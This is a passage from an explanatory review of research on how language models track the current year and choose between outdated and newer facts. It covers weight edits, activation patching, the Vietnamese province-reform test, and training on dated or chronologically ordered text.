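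The researchers tried two other methods on the small OLMo 2 model. For the first, they repeated the fine-tuning with all the years in the examples moved by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. For the second, they edited the weights directly, using one technique that changes a single fact ("The current year is …") and another that changes many associations between years and tenses. This table gives the stated year and then the tense-based year for three of their eight targets:

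| Method | Target 2005 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after training with such prompts | 2005, 2020 | 2029, 2029 | 2058, 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2005, 2020 | 2030, 2029 | 2058, 2050 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 2005, 2023 | 2029, 2022 | 2058, 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at tense | 2023, 1999 | 2023, 2029 | 2023, 2060 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the stated year to within a year of every target. The tense-based year matched only one target exactly, but it moved forward by as much as 30 years. It hardly moved backward, stopping at 2020 for every past target, and it stayed at 2022 when the target was 2223. Each weight edit worked well on the year it was meant to change and left the other almost unchanged.

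van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no existing method updates both years together. They report each method separately, however. Since the tense edit barely affects the stated year, a developer might be able to combine it with a system prompt and move both.

### What the gap means for behaviour

The tense task measures which verb a model is likely to produce after a few words, not whether the model names the right mayor or treats a recent news report as real. A model with a tense-based year of 2023 and a system prompt that gives the year as 2026 might still answer every question correctly.

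Another of the researchers' tests shows that a model's tense-based year can be only weakly linked to how current its answers are. They asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models had tense-based years of 2023 and 2024, but they gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and an older answer that had once been right for 81%. The fine-tuned models gave the current answer for 25% of the prompts and declined to answer 54%.

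Setting the date in a prompt can also change how a model describes its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict figures such as US inflation in June 2023. Each possible value appeared twice among the options, once with a claim to know the outcome already and once as a prediction. With no date in the prompt, GPT-5 chose a claim to know for 39% of the facts. When the prompt told it to answer as if it were the last day of the month before, that fell to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. It was still drawing on what it had learned about the outcome while presenting its answers as predictions. (Dates in a prompt can also change which of several stored facts a model gives.)

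### Models that disputed the date

In 2025 several users described Google models that insisted on the wrong year. Their reports show that the problem occurred, but not how often, because people seldom write about the times a model gets the date right. They also don't show whether other companies' models had the problem less often.

In April 2025 a user posted a conversation with Gemini 2.5 on Google's developer forum under the title *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). The model's written reasoning had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the computer's clock. When the user said that it was 3 April 2025, the model replied that according to its "internal system clock" it was 3 April 2024, though it had no such clock. Another user wrote that a model diagnosing a software fault kept attributing the fault to the computer's date, which was correct.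 Others explained that in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, Gemini could not look up the date unless the user switched on a tool for it.

A missing date can't explain every case. In a reply quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model gave the present date as 3 April 2025, but advised a writer to treat events from January and March 2025 as future possibilities. This looks like the gap between the stated and tense-based years. The model had probably learned from text in which 2025 was still to come. But one reply isn't enough to establish the cause, and researchers have not tested whether models with a larger gap make this mistake more often.

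In November 2025, an early version of Gemini 3 would not accept that it was 2025, according to an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. When he showed it articles and images, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and pointed to details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then realised that he had not turned on the search tool. Once he did, the model found the date and accepted it. He suspected that his version had an outdated system prompt, so the weights may not have been the only cause.

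Models can even treat dates before their documented cutoff as being in the future. van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison, who had asked Google's Nano Banana model about key events of December 2024. It responded that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user describes asking Gemini 3 Pro about current events in February 2026. The model had the date and could search the web, but in its written reasoning it treated news from 2026 as satire, a simulation or a test. It spent much of its effort working out how to handle what it had labelled a hypothetical scenario, though it still gave a reasonable answer nearly every time.

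## Old and new facts stored in the same model

Suppose a user asks in 2026 who the mayor of Tarnbridge is, and the model answers "Ines Varga" when the current mayor is Paul Lind. The model may have learned nothing about Lind, or it may have learned both names but give Varga's because it saw four years of pages about her and one year of pages about him. The stale answer looks the same either way. If the model never learned Lind's name, it needs new text, through training or retrieval, but if it already has the name, a better question might be enough.

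To test whether a model already stores the newer fact, researchers try to get it out of the model without adding it. They put a date in the question, offer a list of options, or change the model's activations while it runs.

### Changes of office-holder in four open models

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata for *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. The changes involved heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The researchers tested four open-weight base models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

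The researchers asked the models each question in two forms. For Tarnbridge, the plain form would be "Who is the mayor of Tarnbridge?" The dated form would add a temporal cue, a date from the newer holder's term, as in "As of 2024, who was the mayor of Tarnbridge?" They compared the probabilities the model gave the two names rather than having it write an answer. A name's score is the average of ln p over its tokens, as in the perplexity formula, so length alone doesn't lower it.

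A record counts as a conflict if the older name scores higher on the plain question and the newer name scores higher on the dated one. To exclude facts the model had probably never learned, the researchers also required the newer name to score at least −3 on the dated question, or about 5% per token. For example, a record would be a conflict if the older name, "Varga", had a probability of 0.3 on the plain question and 0.1 on the dated one, while the newer name, "Lind", had 0.2 and 0.4. If "Lind" reached only 0.02 on the dated question, the researchers would treat the name as missing.

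On the plain question, the models preferred the older name in 53–54% of all records. Depending on the model, 28–66% of the records passed the 5% test, and 4.1–10.3% of those were conflicts. For the conflicts, Hossain and colleagues then put the date in front of the plain question, as in "In 2024: Who is the mayor of Tarnbridge?" The newer name scored higher in 61–81% of them. They conclude that in these cases the model had the newer fact but preferred the older one.

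### How much of the recovery comes from selection

The 61–81% figure measures how often adding a date still fixed a stale answer after the wording changed. It is not the overall rate at which dates fix stale answers, because a record counted as a conflict only if a date had already worked once. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" without a date worked in only 15–42% of cases.

The effect across all 8,746 records was much smaller. The cue raised the share of records where a model preferred the newer name from 46–47% to 48–51%. Where a model had preferred the older name, the cue reversed the preference in about 5% of records for the smallest model and 14% for Llama. In the rest, the model may lack the newer name, or the cue may not be enough to bring it out.

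The cue also changed some answers from the newer name to the older one. The published rates imply that in the smallest model about 210 records switched to the newer name and about 165 to the older one. For Llama, about 640 switched to the newer name and about 245 to the older one. Almost any change of wording will change some answers where the model finds the two names almost equally likely, so many of the smallest model's conflicts may be just these near-ties.

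They can't all be accidents, though, because different models tend to have conflicts over the same facts. Mistral and Llama share 193 conflicts, about five times the 38 or so expected by chance if their conflicts were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues point out that the two Qwen models share only 38, and suggest that having similarly recent training data matters more than belonging to the same family. But the Qwen models have fewer conflicts overall, so they would share only about eight by chance, and their overlap is also about five times the chance level.

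The 53–54% also shouldn't be read as a rate of stale answers, because the "newer" holder of an office need not be the current one. One record, for example, is the change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as French head of state in 2012. The right answer to the plain question has been Emmanuel Macron since 2017, but a model that would give that answer still counts as preferring the older fact if it ranks Sarkozy above Hollande. A model that had learned neither name would also favour the older one about half the time.

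When the researchers let the models write freely, the date prefix produced the newer name in only 1–15% of the conflict cases set aside for testing. Base models often don't answer the question. One wrote that the head of state of Sri Lanka "is the President" instead of giving a name. This is a weakness of testing base models, and assistants may respond to the prefix quite differently.

### Changing the model's internal numbers

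A model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, and the model turns the last token's final list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can overwrite these numbers partway through and see whether the answer changes.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy some of its internal activations from one run into the other. For the Tarnbridge example, they would run the dated question, save the activations for its last token at one layer, and paste them into the same place in a run of the plain question. If the model's preference then switches from Varga to Lind, those activations carried enough information to change it.

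Steering uses one edit for many questions. The researchers calculate the average shift in the model's numbers when they add a date to questions with a known conflict. They then add a multiple of this average shift, or direction, to the model's numbers on questions without a date. As a control, they add a random direction of the same length. The table gives the share of conflict cases in which each method made the newer name score higher.

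| Model | Conflict cases | Date prefix | Patching the best layer | Average shift | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 101 | 61% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 248 | 78% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 | 79% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 81% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

Much of the high patching success also results from the test's design. The copied numbers come from a run in which the model already favored the newer name. The best layer is in the last fifth of the network in every model, and in Llama it is the very last one. Little computation remains at that point, so copying the numbers is close to copying the answer. Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, which is more informative. At the last token, the date makes little difference to the answer until the second half of the network.

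Steering with the average shift clearly worked better than steering in a random direction in the Qwen models, but by only five points in Mistral and seven in Llama. Random edits reversed 18–31% of the conflicts, which suggests that many were close to ties. Steering also doesn't show where in the model the preference is located. On offices that the researchers had not used to calculate the shift, the same edit worked at least as well at an early layer, where patching did almost nothing. The edit also changed 15–21% of the answers that involved no conflict.

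Hossain and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise conflicts from the model's internal numbers on the plain question. On new offices, the detector scored a random conflict case above a random other case with probability between 0.47 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Steering only the cases it flagged recovered 3–8% of the conflicts. So even if a model has the newer name, a system built on it can't yet identify which of its answers a date would correct.

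### How a year selects one of several facts

Two other studies examine what happens inside a model when a date in the prompt does lead it to the right answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The study tested four open models with 7–8 billion weights, each only on facts that the model got right for at least two years with different answers.

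Tokens exchange information only through attention heads, components in each layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers could therefore block the copying between two tokens to test whether the answer depends on it. The answer got worse when they blocked information about the year from reaching Ronaldo's name in the early and middle layers, and also when they blocked it from reaching the last token in the middle and later layers. The year therefore affects the answer along two paths.

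To test how the year affects the model's processing of Ronaldo's name, the researchers copied the activations at the name's last token from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. In tests like this, the answer for the year copied from became more probable, the answer for the year copied into became less probable, and answers for other years hardly changed. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other people's names, had at most about a quarter of the effect. So by the middle layers, the activations at Ronaldo's name reflect what was true of him in 2010, rather than just the year.

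Hossain and colleagues patched only the last token and found an effect only in later layers. Niwa and colleagues patched the name and found the strongest effect in the middle layers. The model may therefore make much of the choice earlier, at the name, before it becomes visible at the end of the prompt in the later layers.

The two paths work in parallel. When Niwa and colleagues left only one open at a time, the separate gains added up to within 7% of the gain with both open. How much each path contributes depends on the kind of fact. For people's political offices, 64–75% of the gain came through the name, compared with 20–46% for sports teams.

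An earlier search for specialised components gives a compatible picture. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that matter for facts tied to a year but not for fixed facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. They found two in Llama 2 and one each in Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3 Mini, all small chat models. Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the right answer to questions with a year:

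| Model | Facts tied to a year | Fixed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The heads are fairly specific to time, but the models kept most of their ability without them, as one would expect if a year can influence the answer along more than one path. The heads also had a weaker effect when the prompt named an event, such as the Athens Olympics, instead of a year. In one example, Park and colleagues strengthened a head's signal and changed Llama 2's answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct president for the year in question. They had found the heads using only eight subjects, including two footballers and two presidencies, and three years between 1999 and 2009.

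Niwa et al. and Park et al. both confirm that a small model can store several dated values of one fact and use a year to choose among them. Both groups include the year in their prompts, so they don't explain which value the model gives when a user leaves out the year.

### Outdated answers and correct choices

Giving a model a list of options can reveal a fact it has stored, even without a date. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a test built from three dated sources: update notices for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. The facts it tests are more obscure than the names of presidents. The correct answer depends on the model's cutoff, so the test doesn't penalise a model for missing later changes.

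The researchers tested twelve open and closed models, which scored up to 31% lower on questions about facts that change than on questions about facts that don't. The models often picked the current answer from a list of options but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words.

A model that picks the newer answer from a list gives weaker evidence of stored knowledge than one that produces it unaided when asked a dated question. Some correct choices may be guesses, since a model choosing at random from four options would pick the current answer a quarter of the time. The list also supplies the newer answer, so the model only has to find it more plausible than the others.

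### A reform that large models had learned about

The best evidence on large models comes from Vietnam, which merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025 and abolished all its districts. Bình Dương province, for example, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models, in Vietnamese, which province various old wards (the smallest administrative units) belong to. It asked each question in three ways: with no prefix, with a prefix giving a date after the reform ("As of [month and year]"), and with a prefix mentioning the 2025 reorganisation.

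A model counted as having learned about the reform if it named only the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models met this standard. On plain questions, 14 of the 20 named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. When only a date was added before the question, six of the 20 were right every time.

This avoids much of the selection problem in Hossain and colleagues' study. Phan and Nguyen selected whole models and then scored every affected ward, including those for which no cue worked. The date prefix also differs from the cue they used for selection, and it doesn't reveal that anything changed. MiniMax M3, which did not pass, rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reorganisation, probably by guessing a neighbouring province. But with the date alone, it and two other models that had improved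 in this way stayed at 8% or below.

Wards in provinces that the reform did not change served as another control. For GPT-6 and most of the Claude models that knew the reform, neither date prefix changed the answers on these wards by more than three points. But the prefixes led Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to replace correct answers with wrong ones, placing about a fifth of these wards in a neighbouring province.

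The position of the date made a large difference. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68–100% of the wards when the system prompt stated today's date. Putting the date in the question as an "as of" prefix, instead of in the system prompt, cut that rate by 74 percentage points for GPT-6. With reasoning on and the prefix in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the current date, and a date in the question as the period being asked about. They ran these comparisons after seeing their main results, usually once per model.

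A model that answers with the old province may still know the new one. The questions name a district that no longer exists, so a reader could reasonably take them to be about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names and left out the districts, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave only the old province in 82% of its answers. The strict score also leaves out useful answers. Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for just 2% of the plain questions, but 86% of its answers mentioned it, usually after the old one.

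Missing knowledge and preference can also occur together, even within one event. When the question mentioned the reorganisation, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two other models named the right new province for 68–84% of the wards, but the right new ward for at most 4% of those that had changed names. The models apparently never learned the new ward names, so a better question won't help with those.

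### From small models to large ones

Only one of the 26 models that Phan and Nguyen ran on their own machines had learned about the reform. The others, with up to 35 billion weights, gave the new province for at most 5% of the affected wards, whatever the question included. After a recent change like this, a small model usually gives a stale answer because it lacks the new fact. The large models that had learned about the reform often had the new province available but didn't give it in response to the plain question. Hossain and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since conflicts were rarest in their smallest model, which also had the fewest newer names to recover. But their four models differ in training data as well as size, and the Vietnamese test covers a single event.

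The plain-question results also vary among large models. Of the nine Claude models that knew the reform, seven gave the new province alone for at most 10% of the wards, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so for 51–52%. The answers don't show whether that improvement came from more text about the new map, different post-training or a different reading of the question.

The experiments on internal numbers all used models with at most about eight billion weights. Nobody has shown whether the two paths that Niwa and colleagues found also exist in a model the size of GPT-6, or whether a date in a system prompt fails there because it never reaches the name in the question. Researchers can't patch a model that they can reach only through a company's interface. They could patch large models with public weights, but Niwa and colleagues' experiments take about 150 times as many runs of the model as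 ordinary prediction.

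## Training models on dated, ordered or time-limited text

Researchers also train models on text they have dated, ordered or divided by period, and compare these models with ones trained in the usual way.

Researchers train models on dated, ordered or time-limited text for two reasons. Some want a model to give the latest fact it has learned, so that it answers "Lind" when asked who the mayor of Tarnbridge is. Others want it to learn when each fact held, so that it answers "Varga" for 2021 and "Lind" for 2024. Success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second, since a model that had learned only Lind's name would be right about 2024 but wrong about 2021. Questions without a date test the first ability, and asking the same question about several years tests the second.

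### Putting the year before the text

The simplest method is to write the date at the start of each training text. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues tried this with T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022). They took a million news articles from each year, split them into sentences and hid names and dates for the model to predict. In one version, they put the article's year of publication before each sentence, as in "year: 2014", so the model learned to predict the hidden words from both the sentence and the year.

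To test the models, the researchers built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions from Wikidata about sports teams, employers, heads of government and similar facts. Each question comes with a year, and the right answer depends on it. The models practised the format on a few TempLAMA questions, none of which shared a subject with the test questions.

Dhingra and colleagues compared three versions of a language model, all trained on articles from 2010–2018. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. "Liverpool" scores 67 out of 100 if the correct answer is "Liverpool F.C.", because it has one of the two words and no extra words.

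| Version | Training text | Total weights | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All years, without dates | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Yearly | Nine separate models, one for each year | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Temporal | All years, with the year before each text | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The year prefix raised the score by 1.5 points on the years the training text covered, and even that may overstate the value of dating the training text. The Uniform version apparently wasn't given the year in the test questions either, so it had to give the same answer for every year. For example, it named Theresa May as head of the UK government in 2011, while the Temporal version correctly named David Cameron. A fairer baseline would have been trained on undated text but given the year in the question.

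The benefit also depended on model size. In the smallest models, with 110 million weights, the prefix made almost no difference (20.5 with it and 20.7 without). In the largest, with 11 billion, it raised the score from 28.4 to 30.5.

No version predicted any of the changes after 2018. The Temporal version did better on 2019–20 because it kept giving answers that had not changed. Its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had stayed the same. On 86 handwritten questions, it became less certain each year about things that move often, such as the NBA All-Star Game. Its uncertainty about things that rarely or never move, such as Seattle's Space Needle, stayed level until 2022. So dated text may teach a model something about how long facts last, but 86 questions are too few to establish how well.

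The prefix helped most when the researchers updated the models with articles from 2019. They drew half of the new training examples from 2019 and half from earlier years. After 10,000 steps, the Temporal version did as well as one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it got only slightly worse on the older years. The Uniform version learned the 2019 facts but got worse on the older ones. A likely reason is that the model can learn both "Varga" after "year: 2022" and "Lind" after "year: 2024", while without the years, learning one name makes the other less probable.

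The prefix gives the date a text was created, not the period when its statements were true. Only about 3.9% of the sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so for nearly all the others the publication year was the only clue to when they were true. Using the publication year works reasonably well for news, which is mostly about the present, but it would work less well for a 2015 history of the Woodstock festival.

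### Fine-tuning towards one year

Adding dates to pretraining text means training the model again. Briefly training a finished model to prefer answers from a chosen year takes less compute. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) did this with Meta's Llama 2, whose answers had fitted 2019 best even though its training cutoff was September 2022.

The researchers first made a set of 20,148 questions, called TAQA, from Wikipedia tables. On average, each question had more than 15 different answers between 2000 and 2023. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions, each paired with the answer for the target year. The questions contained no date, so the model had to learn to prefer that year without being told it. The researchers chose questions that the model could already answer at least some of the time, because they wanted to change which stored answer it gave, not teach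 it new ones.

The table gives F1 scores for the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights. The last column gives each answer's score for whichever year from 2000 to 2023 it matches best.

| Method | 2021 answers | 2022 answers | Best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with the year 2022 and five examples | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning towards 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
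| Fine-tuning towards 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning towards 2022 raised the score for that year by 62%, from 17.2 to 27.9, but a prompt with the year and five examples reached 27.4 without training. Fine-tuning had a clearer lead for 2021, where the matching prompt scored 25.9. Its main advantage is that users don't have to write such a prompt.

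The last column hardly changes, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly affected which stored answers the model gave. Two control experiments support this. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of questions with answers from random years, it did not shift towards recent answers. Training on ordinary trivia questions shifted its answers towards 2017, probably because those questions came from about that time.

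Fine-tuning can also make a model answer as of an earlier year. A version tuned towards 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the original model. Llama 2 was easiest to tune towards 2019, probably because its training data had more text about 2019 than about the last few months the data covered.

This method sets a default year but does not teach the model when each fact was true. A model tuned towards 2022 will still give answers from 2022 to someone who asks in 2026. The "adaptive" version in the table is a partial exception. For each training question, the researchers found the latest year for which the model could give the right answer, then trained it to state that year before answering. This version scored slightly lower for 2022 but gave the most answers that had been right at some time.

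### Source labels and the missing test of dates

Recent work on labelling pretraining text has mostly focused on making training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. The model received the label as input but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10% of training, they removed the labels so that the model would also work without them.

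Among models with 1.6 billion weights trained on 160 billion tokens, the one with labels averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The labels had to be removed near the end of training, because a model that had them throughout scored only 50.3% when the test questions came without labels.

The labels worked equally well when the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string. The model seems to benefit from learning which documents belong together, whatever the label means. A random string for each year could still group documents, but date labels would also need to help the model learn that 2024 comes after 2023 and use a year in a user's question, which random strings would not do.

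*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several labels in models with 1.5 billion weights. Full web addresses and detailed quality scores worked best. With either, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Broad categories of quality or topic gave no noticeable speed-up. The paper did not test dates, but if they behave the same way, a label with the month might help more than one with only the year or decade.

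Their models may have learned some dates anyway, because the web addresses of news articles often include one. Dhingra and colleagues took some publication dates from web addresses. Nobody seems to have checked whether models trained with full addresses answer questions about time better.

Li, Cai and Shen (2026) came closer to a time label in *KoCo*. They used a small language model to label each document with its source, content type and "stability", which could be ephemeral (such as stock prices), decaying (software manuals), long-term (history) or evergreen (mathematics). They then continued training one of Gao and colleagues' models on the labelled text. The model averaged 53.48% on ten tests, compared with 51.64% after the same amount of training without labels.

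The stability label describes how long a document is likely to remain useful, but not when that period began. A software manual from 2015 and one from 2025 would both be labeled "decaying". Leaving out the label lowered the average to 53.32%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ten tests cover subjects such as science and common sense, so they don't measure whether the label helps with facts that change.

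None of these three studies tests dates as labels, so the experiment by Dhingra and colleagues still seems to be the closest test of dated pretraining text. However, it used T5, an old kind of model that had already completed its main training without dates.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels can also make models worse at some tasks. Models trained with the label always present became less able to infer the information it gave from a short text. A model trained with a date on every document might similarly become worse at working out the period from a short question. Gao and colleagues' final stage without labels might reduce this problem, but nobody has tested that for dates.

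### Training in date order

Developers normally shuffle training text, so a page from 2018 may come after one from 2024. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested training on text in date order instead. They trained two 6-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion Common Crawl tokens each. One was trained on the crawls from 2018 to 2025 in order, with about 315 billion tokens from each year, and the other on shuffled text from crawls made between 2020 and 2024.

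They saved a version of the ordered model after each year's text. Before testing a version, they trained it for another 30,000 steps on text from the same year while gradually making smaller changes to its weights. This process, called a cooldown, usually improves a model's final performance.

For the test, they built KairosQA from 7,167 Wikidata items, each pairing a subject with a relation, such as a team and its head coach. Every item's answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 90% of the 2024 questions are about sports teams, awards, head coaches or public positions. Every question names a year, and the model has to rank about four possible answers, most of them correct for the same subject in other years. A model that can name all of a team's coaches could still fail if it can't match each one to the years they had the job.

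| Year in the question | Ordered model, % correct |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 |
| 2019 | 33.2 |
| 2020 | 32.4 |
| 2021 | 33.8 |
| 2022 | 35.2 |
| 2023 | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 38.6 |
| 2025 | 38.3 |

The shuffled model had the opposite pattern. It did best on 2015 and 2020, then fell almost to the level of guessing for 2024, although its training text ran through that year. Training it for longer hardly changed this. Recent open models from companies including Meta, Google and Alibaba also did worse on recent years. Larger models in the same family scored higher overall but declined in the same way.

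The ordered model's scores are still low. With four options, guessing gives about 25%. A model that knew 18% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same 38.6%. For 2020, the equivalent share of known answers is 10%. Popularity also mattered when the model had to write its own answers for 2024. Its F1 score was about 40 for the most popular tenth of subjects, but only 10 to 15 for the less popular half.

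The model trained on text in chronological order had weaker general abilities than the model trained on shuffled text for the first half of training, but it had caught up by the end. It did lose some of what it had learned about earlier years. Each saved version did best on the year before its last training text, and the model's advantage on that year shrank as it trained on later text.

Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to recover the older facts. They first averaged the weights of the yearly versions. An equal average scored 29.7% for 2018 and 23.7% for 2025. Giving more weight to the recent versions helped, but both averages did worse than the final model on every year. They then drew half of the final cooldown text from 2020. This slightly improved the ranking of answers for older years but lowered scores for 2021–2025.

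### What the ordered model's lead can prove

The two models differ in more than the order of their text, since only the ordered model read crawls from 2018, 2019 and 2025. The 2025 text matters most for the comparison on 2024, because people keep writing about a year's coaches and award winners after it ends. The shuffled model lacked that text, so its poor score for 2024 is partly to be expected.

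The extra year can't explain the whole difference. Like the shuffled model, the ordered version saved after 2024 had read nothing from 2025, but it did best on 2023, while the shuffled model's last peak was in 2020. The shuffled model may have had an advantage for these years. If its 2.5 trillion tokens were spread evenly over five years, it read about 500 billion from each, compared with 315 billion for the ordered model.

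Fabre and colleagues argue that the text from 2018 and 2019 gave the ordered model no advantage because older crawls produce weaker models. Their evidence is indirect. They repeated the cooldown of the 2021 version with text from 2024, and its general score rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. The result shows that 2024 text was better than 2021 text on general tests, but it doesn't measure what a model learns about 2018 from text of that period.

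It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the cooldown. The extra 30,000 steps amount to about 126 billion tokens, all from the latest year. A developer might get much of the same benefit by shuffling most of the text and saving the newest for the cooldown. That would be easier to add to an existing training plan, but the experiment doesn't include a model trained this way.

KairosQA also doesn't show which answer the ordered model would give if the user left out the year. Fabre and colleagues tried the TAQA questions, which have no dates, but their models and most of the others scored below 10 and differed too little to compare. Training in date order has improved recall of recent facts when the question gives the year, but it is still unclear whether it also makes "Lind" the default answer.

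### Switching off the later experts

Another approach is to train a separate model on each period. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six small models, called experts, on text from successive two-year periods, from 2013–14 to 2023–24. Each expert has 480 million weights, and together they were trained on about 100 billion tokens. When a question has a date, the system switches off every expert trained on text from a later period and combines the predictions of the rest.

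Suppose someone asks who was mayor of Tarnbridge in 2018, when Varga's predecessor, Nora Falk, still held the post. In this invented example, the experts give these probabilities to the two names:

| Expert | Used for a 2018 question? | Falk | Varga |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 2015–16 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 2017–18 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 2019–20 | No | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2021–22 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 |
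| 2023–24 | No | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The simplest version of TiMoE gives each active expert an equal weight, here one third. The combined probability of "Falk" is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.40, and that of "Varga" is 0.02. If all six experts took part, the probabilities would be 0.28 for "Falk" and 0.31 for "Varga", so the system would name Varga, who had not yet taken office. Other versions use a small network to choose the weights, so that the 2017–18 expert can count for more than the older ones.

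The dates are only as precise as the two-year periods. For a question about January 2018, the system uses an expert trained on text from as late as December 2018. The periods are based on crawl dates, so each expert is also trained on many older pages. These make the newest facts harder to learn, though they don't let in later information.

Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers are labelled as past, future or irrelevant. The two versions with learned weights were about three percentage points more accurate than open models with around 3 billion parameters, which were given the date in the prompt. Six experts have 2.9 billion parameters in total, so the system is about the same size as those models when all the experts are on, although Faro and colleagues stress how small the experts are.

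The TiMoE paper reports that its method cut errors involving future knowledge by up to 15%. Elsewhere, it applies the same figure to answers from the wrong period in general, and its detailed results emphasise a fall in outdated and irrelevant answers. The 15% is therefore weak evidence of a drop in future-knowledge errors specifically. Some of these errors would remain even if the separation between periods were perfect, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a later office-holder's name by chance.

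Dividing the text lowers general ability. The best versions averaged 49.6% on eight general tests, while a single model trained on all 100 billion tokens averaged 52.5%. Each expert was trained on only 9 to 25 billion tokens, and combining their predictions did not fully make up for this. But a developer can add an expert for 2025–26 without changing the older ones, so training on new text can't erase what they learned.

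### A separate model for each year

Yan and colleagues trained twelve full models, called DatedGPT, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. To check the cutoffs, they measured perplexity on news headlines from different years. For the 2020 model, perplexity began to rise steadily around 2020, as it should if the training data contained nothing later.

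Later information can enter a model through fine-tuning examples as well as pretraining text, because people or newer models have often written the examples recently. Yan and colleagues therefore made a separate set of about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year. A 2026 model wrote the pairs from that year's documents, but it was allowed to use only words from the source document and a fixed list of common function words. A program discarded any pair that broke this rule.

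Models trained only on text from before a chosen date are mainly for testing forecasts. Suppose an investor wants to know whether a language model could have predicted share prices from 2018 news. A current model may have learned what happened to the companies afterwards, which would make its predictions look better than they could have been at the time. Economists call this lookahead bias.

Yan and colleagues had their models classify 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When they rated each headline with the model whose cutoff was the end of the previous year, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.283% higher return the next day. When they used the 2024 model for all the headlines, the figure was 0.330%.

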